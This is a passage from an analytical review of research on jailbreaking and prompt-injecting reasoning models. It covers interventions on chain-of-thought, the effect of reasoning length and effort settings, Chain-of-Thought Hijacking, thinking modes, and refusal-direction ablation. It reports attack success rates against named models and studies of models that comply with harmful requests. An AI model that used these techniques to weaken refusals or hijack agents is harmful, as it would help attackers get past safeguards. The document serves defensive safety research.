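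Ordinary training may do little to reduce the second factor. Peng and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning commonly rewards only a model's final answer, while a deployed model may have to continue from a flawed start. A model that rarely writes harmful openings also gets little practice at abandoning them, as Qi and colleagues noted about answers. Larger models may also be better at continuing whatever text they are given. This would help explain the reversed trend that Yang and colleagues found, though they didn't test it.

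Edelman and colleagues found more direct evidence that training against one misleading cue can leave a model open to another. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading wording and another to ignore fake template markers. Each version did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. But training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading wording, and training on wording gave only slight protection against a few kinds of fake marker.

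### Recovery from inserted errors

Models appear much more robust in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), who tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, keeping only problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others added noise, a wrong step, a false fact or the start of an unrelated line of reasoning. The model then continued eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

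By this standard, the models recovered from most changes almost every time, and larger models generally did better. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, with a chance to reason between those steps.

This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but they put the foreign text first, whereas in the recovery study the model had usually done some correct work on the right problem before the insertion. A result from von Recum and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. On logic problems, they inserted an unrelated line of reasoning 10% of the way through and found that adding the word "Wait" after it raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points on average. Since robustness can't exceed 100%, it must have been below 80% without the extra word. At the 90% point, the same word added only 6.7 points.

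Recovery made the reasoning longer. A random paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened it by 53–665%, depending on the model. A wrong step lengthened it by 9–32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote nearly five times as much as usual after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one, so its increase is weak evidence of how much fixing an error lengthens the reasoning.

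Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from insertions. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a trace expressed doubt. This share jumped after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. But when another model paraphrased the trace so far without changing its content, the share afterwards fell below 8%, most models wrote less, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The loss of doubt may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because paraphrasing altered the entire trace up to that point, while the other changes affected a single step.

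A model can recover without knowing that anyone has tampered with its trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open-weight models that someone might have edited their traces, then asked whether this had happened. The models were usually only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would have been right half the time. On two of the three sets of questions, most of their scores were not significantly above chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. In early tests without a warning, the models did no better than chance. They were no better at spotting edits to their own traces than edits to other models' traces.

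When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace contained an irrelevant step, the models found it 42.5–89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They almost never found a paraphrased or deleted step. In a related test, detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the previous one. A fluent but false claim of permission, inserted into a trace about the same request, might be equally hard to notice.

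### A wrong result after correct steps

Sometimes changing only the result of a calculation is enough to mislead a model. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took correct working by DeepSeek-R1, altered digits in the result, and showed it to five reasoning models that could solve the problem unaided. On word problems with one digit changed, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong result every time. OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time and o3-mini never did. (These rates are conversions of the researchers' own score, which runs from 0.5 for full resistance to 1 for full adoption.)

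The test used only six word problems, and the results look noisy. Telling the models that the working contained errors lowered DeepSeek-R1's rate to about two-thirds but raised o3-mini's from zero to half. The altered working appeared in the prompt, labelled as the model's previous thought, so the experiment shows only how far models trust a quoted trace, not how they treat one they are still writing.

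In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) ran a larger test, mostly on ordinary language models. He gave them correct reasoning for grade-school mathematics problems, followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including one that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, followed the wrong answer 63–100% of the time. The rate was 30% for Phi-4 (14B) and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B.

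Garcia warns that researchers running these experiments can mistake where an answer appears for where the important reasoning happens. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points when that part stated the answer, but by only 4 points when he had removed the answer line. The same problem may make models look better at recovering than they are, because a trace interrupted at 90% of its length may already contain the correct answer, which the model can copy without repairing anything.

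### Can the model check what someone inserted?

The strongest evidence of recovery comes from mathematics, science and logic, while the most successful attacks use harmful requests. One possible explanation is that a model can check a wrong step in a calculation by rereading the question and redoing the sum, but the prompt usually doesn't contain the rules the model would need to check a false claim that a request is permitted.

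The designs differ in too many other ways for a comparison between studies to settle this.

| Study | Position of the inserted text | Correct reasoning before it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | User's message or web page | None | Harmful requests, agent tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Start of the trace | None | Mathematics, science, programming, harmful requests |
| Peng and colleagues | Start of the trace | None | Harmful requests, over-refusal, mathematics |
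| von Recum and colleagues | 10–90% through the trace | The model's own | Mathematics, science, logic |
| Cui and colleagues | Prompt | DeepSeek-R1's | Arithmetic, word problems |
| Garcia | End of a supplied solution | The supplied solution's | Mainly mathematics |

None of these studies tests the explanation directly, and some of their results count against it. Peng and colleagues found that flawed openings also led to more wrong answers in mathematics and more refusals of harmless requests. Yang and colleagues also saw much worse performance on problems whose answers a model could check. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones, although a model that examined the absurd ones at all should have rejected them easily. These results suggest that models often don't check inserted reasoning even when they could.

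A finding by Cui and colleagues fits the explanation better. Models generally became more likely to detect a false result in long additions and multiplications as the number of altered digits grew, perhaps because a large error is easier to spot without redoing the calculation.

A direct test would insert the same false permission at the same point in the same model's trace, once with the real rules in the prompt and once without them. If recovery depends on checking the permission against the rules, the model should recover more often when it can read them.

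## Experiments that vary the length of the reasoning

If a model recovers better when it can check a claim against a written rule, more time to check should help too. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that it often does in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Other researchers have since reported that longer reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "longer", which can mean more reasoning about the request, more reasoning about something else, a longer prompt, or a higher effort setting.

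### More reasoning against the same attack

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, without training them to resist the attacks. In the simplest tests, they told the model to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. These tasks are artificial, but they leave no doubt about whether an attack succeeded.

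Some attacks gave the model many examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second language model, which had up to 25 tries and revised its attack after each failure. White-box attackers could also use "soft tokens", which are vectors that stand in for words and can be optimised directly. At a fixed level of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. The same usually happened when the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read. Soft tokens were harder to resist. More reasoning helped on nearly every task, but an attacker with enough unrestricted soft tokens almost always succeeded.

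A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low reasoning effort, worked more often at moderate effort, and failed again at high effort. The researchers suggest that a model needs some reasoning just to carry out the attacker's instruction. Comparing only low and moderate effort would have suggested that reasoning makes this attack easier.

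Results on harmful requests were mixed. In one test, the researchers combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. By this measure, the models became safer with almost every increase in reasoning effort. But an automated attacker that could reword the requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the models, because rewording a request to remove its harmful purpose may leave only a question that OpenAI's rules allow the model to answer. They compare the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law but not to settle what an unclear law should say.

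Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five effort levels without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the standard errors at the lowest and highest levels would be about 2.3 and 4.9 attempts. The difference between those two averages would then be about twice its own standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

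The researchers next tried each successful prompt at the other four effort levels. At the lowest level 36% of these prompts worked, compared with 19% at the highest. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of effort. The prompts tried at the lowest level had succeeded at higher, more robust levels, so they were likely stronger than those tried at the highest level.

Within every effort level except the lowest, the pattern reversed, and attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of replies with the most reasoning than on replies with a median amount. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and describe models trapped in unproductive loops. The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing input could both lengthen the reasoning and mislead the model. The same caution applies to later studies that found harmful replies were longer than safe ones.

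An attacker may also try to shorten the reasoning. The researchers found a prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made another attack considerably more successful, but it had much less effect on o1-preview. This "think less" attack resembles the attacks that empty the trace, except that it leaves some reasoning. Developers could detect it by watching for unusually short traces. Most of the study's other attacks barely changed how long the models reasoned, so they must have worked in some other way.

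### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

Wu, Xiang and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that open-weight models also benefit from longer reasoning on some tasks. They tested 12 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets that ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a trace reached its budget, they closed it and asked for the answer. If a model was about to end its trace early, they added "Wait" so that it would continue.

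Over that range, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and the share of secret-key extraction attempts it resisted rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect. Length made little difference on harmful requests, where the model had to rely on its training. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

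Wu and colleagues then scored only the reasoning traces, not the answers, to see what an attacker could gain by reading the traces. Longer reasoning looked much worse by this measure. On the planted instructions, the score of DeepSeek's 14B model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20–40 points.

The reversal is partly arithmetic. Suppose that each token in a trace has the same small chance p of being unsafe. The probability that a trace of L tokens contains at least one unsafe token is

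P(L) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing unsafe text, the probability that a trace contains any is 1% at 100 tokens and 80% at 16,000. The probability also rises with length if the chance varies from token to token, because a longer trace still includes its own opening. An unsafe opening makes the whole trace count as unsafe, even if the model later corrects itself. The score therefore shows how much unsafe text a longer trace exposes, but doesn't show that the model becomes easier to persuade.

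An attacker who wants a secret key or harmful instructions can take them from a visible reasoning trace even if the model refuses in its answer. But planting an instruction in a document usually works only if the model acts on it, so a mention in the trace helps the attacker little.

Hiding the trace still leaves some risk, because some models can use tools while they reason. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their traces. The rate at which Phi-4-Reasoning avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Hidden traces can also leak. In a public contest, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

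### Harmless reasoning before a harmful request

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that long reasoning can weaken refusals. They first tested s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. It complied with harmful requests 27% of the time when a short placeholder replaced its reasoning trace, 51% with its natural reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning. However, the last condition changed the prompt as well as the length of the trace, and encouraging a model to work carefully through a task may itself make it more likely to do the task.

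The attack itself puts long harmless reasoning before the harmful request. The researchers tested it on 100 HarmBench requests and four commercial models from 2025. The harmful-compliance rate was 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (compared with 69% for the best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models), 94% for o4-mini (65%), 100% for Grok 3 mini (66%) and 94% for Claude 4 Sonnet (22%). The standard errors of the new rates are at most about 2.4 points, so chance can't explain the improvement.

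It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the length of the reasoning. The attack makes the prompt longer, changes the subject and gives the model something else to reason about. It also differs from earlier attacks in other ways, and the attacker could revise a prompt after seeing the target's response. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require a control that used equally long harmless text requiring no reasoning and allowed the same number of tries. Zhao and colleagues propose that the harmless reasoning dilutes a refusal signal inside the model.

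The researchers also varied the effort setting of GPT-5-mini on 50 requests. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness, but the sample is too small to reveal any trend. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n requests is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.063

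or about 6 points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 9 points, which is more than the largest gap in the results. In whole numbers, the attack succeeded on 36, 38 and 34 requests. If effort had no effect, a chi-squared test indicates that differences at least this large would occur about two-thirds of the time.

That calculation treats the three groups of requests as independent. If the researchers used the same 50 requests at each level, they could run a more sensitive paired test, but the trend would still not be statistically significant. Low effort produced four more successes than high effort. Even if those four were the only requests on which the two levels differed, a gap this large would occur 12.5% of the time by chance.

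The test can't rule out a substantial effect either. The 95% confidence interval for the change from minimal to high effort runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 14. This range includes the 17-point fall OpenAI found when it reused human attackers' prompts at other effort levels. Zhao and colleagues also say they aren't sure that GPT-5-mini's effort setting directly controls the length of its reasoning.

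### No reasoning, some reasoning and forced reasoning

Both removing the trace and lengthening it can make a model safer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, tested six of the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models under four conditions. In the first, the trace was empty, and in the second, it held a short sentence stating that the request needed little thought. In the third, the model reasoned as usual, and in the fourth, it had to keep reasoning until it had tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe replies to 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT.

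| Model | Empty trace | Short sentence | Usual reasoning | Forced longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| 8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| 14B | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| 32B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| 70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |

The researchers also used 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised with known jailbreak tactics. With the models' usual reasoning, 49–67% of replies were safe, compared with 89–99% with an empty reasoning trace. Forcing the models to reason for longer raised the share of safe replies by only 2–12 points over usual reasoning. For four of the six models, the gain was about 3 points or less, which could easily be chance with 250 prompts.

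Jiang and colleagues' scoring favours the empty trace, because their judge considered the trace and the answer together and an empty trace can't contain anything unsafe. In their separate breakdown of StrongREJECT replies, both the trace and the answer were safe in 41% of replies, and only the answer was safe in another 22%. Judging answers alone would therefore have raised the share of safe replies to about 64%, still far below the 95–99.7% that the models reached with an empty trace.

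An empty trace may make a refusal more likely because DeepSeek's training examples paired empty traces with refusals. This would fit DeepSeek's warning that the models sometimes write empty blocks unprompted, but Jiang and colleagues don't test this explanation. Another possibility is that an empty trace brings back safety training that a model had before it learned to reason. That could explain the 70B model, which DeepSeek built from Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but it fits the other five less well because they started from base or mathematics models.

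Their results agree with those for s1-32B that replacing the trace makes a model safer. The two studies disagree about the effect of lengthening it, perhaps because they lengthened it differently. Jiang and colleagues used words such as "Wait", which invite a model to reconsider, while Zhao and colleagues encouraged it to work through the task. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, "Wait" helped models recover from unrelated text inserted early in a trace. But Wu and colleagues also lengthened traces with "Wait" and saw no improvement on harmful requests, which counts against wording as the explanation.

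Findings on short traces also seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that models were much safer with no trace, while Wu and colleagues found that the budget hardly mattered on harmful requests. But Wu and colleagues' smallest budget still let the model write 100 tokens of its own. If those first tokens largely determine the outcome, removing the whole trace could have a large effect even though cutting only the later tokens would have little.

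A result from Ri and colleagues supports this explanation. They cut reasoning traces at five points, from 20% to 100% of their length, and sampled eight answers from each. They measured how much those answers disagreed about refusing, using 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. The measure is 1 when answers split evenly and 0 when all agree. With only the first fifth of the trace, it was already below 0.2, roughly the value when 19 of every 20 answers agree. Making the models think past their natural stopping point didn't change this. Ri and colleagues tested different models from Jiang and colleagues, so the gains from forced reasoning in the table may be specific to DeepSeek's models.

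### Thinking on and thinking off

Models that can turn thinking on or off let researchers compare the two modes with the same weights. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compares them in four Qwen3 models, using four attacks and two sets of requests. Thinking raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests in 29 of the 32 comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, the rate rose from 0.8% to 9.2% with adversarial suffixes and from 23% to 40% with AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts. The clearest exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate fell from 76% to 55% under an attack that puts a worked example in the prompt.

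The evidence is a little weaker than the count implies, because each model's AutoDAN results differ by at most 0.1 points between the two sets of requests, which looks like a copying error. Without the duplicates, the rate rose in 25 of 28 comparisons. Yang's instructions to the judges also include a sample reply with its reasoning trace. If the judges read the traces in the experiment too, some of the increase may come from replies with a harmful trace but a harmless answer.

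Yang's larger gaps come from a weaker comparison. DeepSeek's small reasoning models had no official way to turn reasoning off, so Yang compared them with ordinary models from Alibaba and Meta. With adversarial suffixes, the rate on AdvBench was 3% for Alibaba's 1.5B model and 86% for DeepSeek's. The two models were trained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. On three commercial systems, thinking raised the rate in 19 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in three. One of those systems, DeepSeek's, also used different models with thinking on and off.

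Yang reports that about 80% of harmful replies contained refusal phrases, and concludes that the models mostly knew the requests were harmful. The list of phrases is too broad to support this, because it includes "is not", "never" and "I must", which could appear in almost any long reply.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found a similar effect with a different judge and six other attacks. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B gave safe replies to 99.0% of AdvBench requests with thinking off and 97.3% with it on. Under attack, these rates fell to 75.6% and 52.0%. The gap was larger for Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B, which gave safe replies 84.3% of the time without thinking and 42.1% with it.

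Under attack, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe replies 24.4% of the time without thinking and 48.0% of the time with thinking. A system prompt that described the model as a safe assistant lowered these shares to 1.2% and 9.2%. This narrowed the gap from 24 points to 8 but widened it in relative terms. Thinking roughly doubled the share of unsafe replies without the prompt and increased it nearly eightfold with the prompt.

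Thinking can also make models more vulnerable to instructions planted in the material they process. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) tested Qwen-Flash as a tool-using agent and found that thinking raised the attacks' success rate in nearly all scenarios. In banking tasks with simple planted instructions, the rate rose from 33% to 66%. The study suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected goals but no better at spotting them. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar explanation for the attack that worked best at moderate effort.

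Thinking also didn't help more recent commercial models detect attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models with thinking on and off. All of them did worse with thinking on, as measured by a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. However, the test allowed only 1,024 tokens of thinking for Gemini and Claude and used the low effort setting for GPT. The result also doesn't measure harmful compliance, because a model that misclassifies an attack might still refuse it.

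All comparisons of thinking and no-thinking modes may understate the effect of thinking, because models often keep reasoning when thinking is turned off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also reports this problem. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that when researchers trained a model only in no-thinking mode, much of its improvement came from thinking behaviour that leaked into that mode.

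### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Some researchers compare reasoning models with ordinary ones instead of switching modes. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) took one model of each kind from each of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families and ran 35 automated tests, or probes, on all six. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the ordinary ones.

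This small advantage depends on the number of probes of each type. Nearly half of the 35 probes used role-play, while two other types had one probe each. If each of the seven types counts equally, the averages become 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the ordinary ones, so the advantage disappears.

The differences between types of attack are much larger than either average. Attempts to make reasoning models produce malicious web code succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary models. Reasoning models also wrote malware less often, at 66% compared with 84%. But they were more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes, which worked 30% of the time compared with 8%, and to an automated attack that revises its prompts over several rounds, which worked 63% of the time compared with 31%.

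Even for a single attack, the effect of reasoning differed between families. The automated attack succeeded 4% of the time on DeepSeek's ordinary model and 81% on its reasoning model. In the Llama family, the rate fell from 48% to 26%. Krishna and colleagues used only one probe for this attack, and their pairs are not close matches. The Llama pair, for example, compares a 70B model from Meta with a 49B reasoning model from NVIDIA. Still, such large differences in opposite directions suggest that a model's training matters at least as much as whether it reasons.

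### What each study made longer

Sorting the results by what changed removes some of the contradictions.

| What changed | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, with an explicit rule in the prompt | Zaremba and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | Attacks usually failed more often |
| Longer reasoning about harmful requests | Wu and colleagues | Little change in the answers |
| Longer reasoning about harmful requests | Jiang and colleagues | Safer than usual reasoning, but less safe than an empty trace |
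| Longer reasoning about harmful requests | Zhao and colleagues, on s1-32B | Less safe |
| Harmless reasoning before the request | Zhao and colleagues, on commercial models | Much less safe |
| Longer prompt filled with examples | Zaremba and colleagues | Attacks succeeded more often |
| Higher effort setting | Zaremba and colleagues, with human attackers | Somewhat safer |
| Higher effort setting | Zhao and colleagues, on GPT-5-mini | No detectable trend |
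| Thinking on instead of off | Yang, Wang, Yang and colleagues | Usually less safe |

The findings of Zaremba and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues are compatible. A model can use extra reasoning to apply a rule in its prompt and still become less likely to refuse after long reasoning about something harmless. OpenAI's work on nerd sniping already allowed for this possibility by warning that attackers might get a model to spend its effort on tasks unrelated to the rules.

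Experiments should also separate the length of the prompt from the length of the reasoning. In OpenAI's experiments, attacks succeeded more often when the prompt contained more examples, and less often when the model reasoned for longer about the same prompt. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking lengthens both, and a total token count would not distinguish them.

Sorting the studies leaves two disagreements. First, studies of longer reasoning about harmful requests report three different results, even though they measure roughly the same thing. Second, thinking usually made Qwen3 models more compliant, but in the experiments by Ri and colleagues it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

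### Whether safety training explains the rest

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when its training has covered the kinds of material that appear in an attack. The proposal is meant to explain why reasoning helped so little in OpenAI's test with images altered to fool a model, where the largest amount of reasoning lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%.

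The researchers tested the idea on three related models that read images and text, with little, moderate or extensive training on altered images. A white-box attacker changed a picture to make each model write a chosen sentence, and the researchers told the model to ignore any text in the picture. This instruction made the attack much harder on the model with extensive training, made hardly any difference on the one with moderate training, and made the attack easier on the one with little training.

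In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues started with a reasoning model built on GPT-OSS-20B. Longer reasoning did little to protect it from altered images at first, but helped significantly after they retrained the part that processes images. Because they changed only one part of one model, this is better evidence about training than a comparison between models from different companies. The result may not carry over to jailbreaks, though, because an altered image can prevent a model from recognizing what is in the picture, whereas a model under a text attack can usually still read the harmful request.

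The results on text loosely fit the proposal. OpenAI trained o1 and GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules, and extra reasoning made the o1 models safer on several tests and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. Reasoning usually increased harmful compliance in s1-32B, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's smaller models. If a model has learned to use its reasoning trace mainly to solve problems, more reasoning may help it work out how to do what the user asked.

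The attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 94% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini, so training a model to reason about rules evidently doesn't protect it once it starts reasoning about something else.

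## Measurements inside the model: where refusal weakens

Zhao and colleagues tested their idea that long harmless reasoning dilutes a refusal signal by looking for the signal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text.

### The refusal direction and the refusal component

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal in ordinary chat models. Researchers estimate this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

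The refusal component measures how far the last token's activation lies along that arrow. Zhao and colleagues define it as

R = h · v

where h is the activation of the last token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The last token matters because the model computes its next word from that activation.

Suppose that activations had two dimensions instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The component along v is 6.2 for the harmful average and 1.2 for the harmless one. If the last token's activation is (4, 3), its component is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, nearer to the harmful average. If long reasoning moves the activation to (4, 1), the component falls to 3.2, slightly nearer to the harmless average. An activation of (0, 4) would also have a component of 3.2, because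 the component doesn't measure differences at right angles to v.

### Testing whether the direction matters

To test whether the refusal direction affects behavior or merely accompanies refusal, Zhao and colleagues intervened on Qwen3-14B's activations. When they removed the direction, the harmful-compliance rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 11% to 91%. When they added it while the model handled harmless instructions, compliance fell from 94% to 1%. The direction evidently influences whether the model refuses.

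A DeepSeek model judged the replies to harmful requests, while replies to harmless ones were classified by searching for refusal phrases. Phrase searches can be unreliable on reasoning models. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) checked one against human labels for 50 replies and found that it recognised only 36% of refusals, though it never mistook a compliant reply for a refusal. Such misses would make compliance look too high, so they can't explain a compliance rate of 1%.

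Zhao and colleagues also chose their direction from several candidates, partly because it had strong effects on refusal. That is reasonable when looking for a control, but a typical candidate would have smaller effects.

### What happened as the trace grew

The interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show that long reasoning weakens refusal. To test this, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a puzzle followed by an instruction and measured the refusal component after reasoning traces of six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For both plain and disguised harmful instructions, the component in the model's later layers fell as the traces got longer. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend, but more weakly, between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

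The shorter traces are copies of the longest one with text cut from the middle. The beginning and end stay the same, so the traces are unlikely to differ in subject. But the cut leaves a gap in the puzzle's solution, and a model may react to the gap as well as to the length.

A bigger problem is that Zhao and colleagues measured the component after the model had finished the puzzle but before it began to reason about the harmful request. The signal might recover once the model turned to that request. A low component therefore shows that the refusal signal is weaker when the model starts its assessment, but not that it is still weak when the model answers.

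The researchers then measured attention, dividing the total weight on the harmful words in the prompt by the total weight on the puzzle words. Both groups of words stay the same as the trace grows, so a longer trace doesn't automatically lower the ratio. The ratio fell 17%, from 0.190 with a 1,000-token trace to 0.158 with a 4,000-token trace. Limited GPU memory prevented measurements on longer traces. We can't tell from these data whether attention kept moving away from the harmful words between 4,000 and 47,000 tokens, the range that includes most of the trace lengths in the component test.

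Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the drop in attention to harmful words causes refusal to weaken. Each layer contains many attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens differently. They disabled 60 heads whose attention to the harmful words had fallen as the trace grew. The refusal component was then nearly the same for harmful and harmless instructions, and refusals fell sharply. Disabling randomly chosen heads had much less effect.

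There is causal evidence that the direction and these heads affect refusal, but only correlational evidence that the attack succeeds by weakening them. A stronger experiment would run the attack, restore the refusal component to its usual level, and check whether the refusals return.

### A simple model of dilution

*RAPO* offers a mathematical model of how harmless material could weaken a refusal signal. It treats a prompt as the average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k harmless ones, such as a role-play setting or a piece of code wrapped around the request:

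x = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

Each concept is a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. A safety vector w assigns the harmful concept a score of δ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and assigns every harmless concept a score of 0. The score of the whole prompt is therefore

w · x = δ / (k + 1)

Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is at least δ/4. A harmful request on its own scores δ, so the model refuses it. Adding three harmless concepts lowers the score to δ/4, and the model still refuses. Adding a fourth lowers it to δ/5, and the model complies.

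The threshold of δ/4 is only an illustration. *RAPO* sets the threshold at δ, the score of a bare harmful request, so even one harmless concept would get a request past a model that didn't reason about safety. This is too pessimistic for real models, which often refuse disguised requests.

In *RAPO*'s model, reasoning can restore the signal. Each step in the trace that identifies the harm raises the score, so that after t such steps it is

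[δ + ηt(1 − δ)] / (k + 1)

where η measures how strongly each step counts. With δ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and the illustrative threshold of δ/4, a prompt with 7 harmless concepts needs 10 of these steps before the model refuses, and a prompt with 11 needs 20. *RAPO* proves that with its own threshold the required number grows in proportion to k. A model that writes one sentence about safety however complicated the prompt is would therefore fail on the complicated ones.

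The model makes strong assumptions. It gives every concept equal weight, and it counts the tenth statement that a request is harmful as much as the first. It also assumes that harmless concepts add nothing to the score, although an odd role-play setting might make a real model more likely to refuse.

It also implies that reasoning about harmless concepts leaves the score unchanged, because those concepts already score 0. The k in the formula counts concepts in the prompt, not tokens in the trace. The model may help explain why disguised requests work, but it doesn't explain the fall in Qwen3-14B's refusal component, because in that experiment the prompt stayed the same and only the trace grew.

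Averaging alone cannot explain why Zhao and colleagues' attention ratio fell. If the average included the trace, every harmless token would dilute the signal a little more, but plain averaging would weaken the harmful words and the puzzle words equally, so the ratio would stay constant.

*RAPO* also reports measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, using a benchmark with three levels of attack complexity. The harmful-compliance rate rose from 9% at the simplest level to 36% and then 58%. At each level, traces that ended in refusal contained a larger share of safety reasoning than those that ended in compliance. From the simplest level to the hardest, that share fell from 55% to 25% for refusals and from 27% to 6% for compliant replies.

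The proof concerns the amount of safety reasoning rather than its share of the trace, which can fall just because the rest of the trace gets longer. Average traces grew from 371 tokens to 712 and then 1,096. If refusals and compliant replies had traces of similar length, the model wrote roughly 195, 240 and 155 tokens of safety reasoning at the three levels. These estimates fit *RAPO*'s claim that safety reasoning doesn't keep up with complexity. However, the researchers identified safety reasoning by searching for words such as "cannot", "avoid" and "refrain", which a model tends to use when it is about to refuse. The larger share in refusals may therefore be partly a result of the decision to refuse rather than its cause.

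### Refusal also depends on the trace

Yang, Meier and colleagues tested whether one internal signal controls refusal in DeepSeek's 8B model. If it does, changing that signal should work whatever the reasoning trace contains. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, pushed its activations away from refusal, and varied what happened to the trace.

| Activations changed? | Reasoning trace | Compliance |
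|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written while the activations were changed | 94% |
| No | Reused from the previous condition | 48% |

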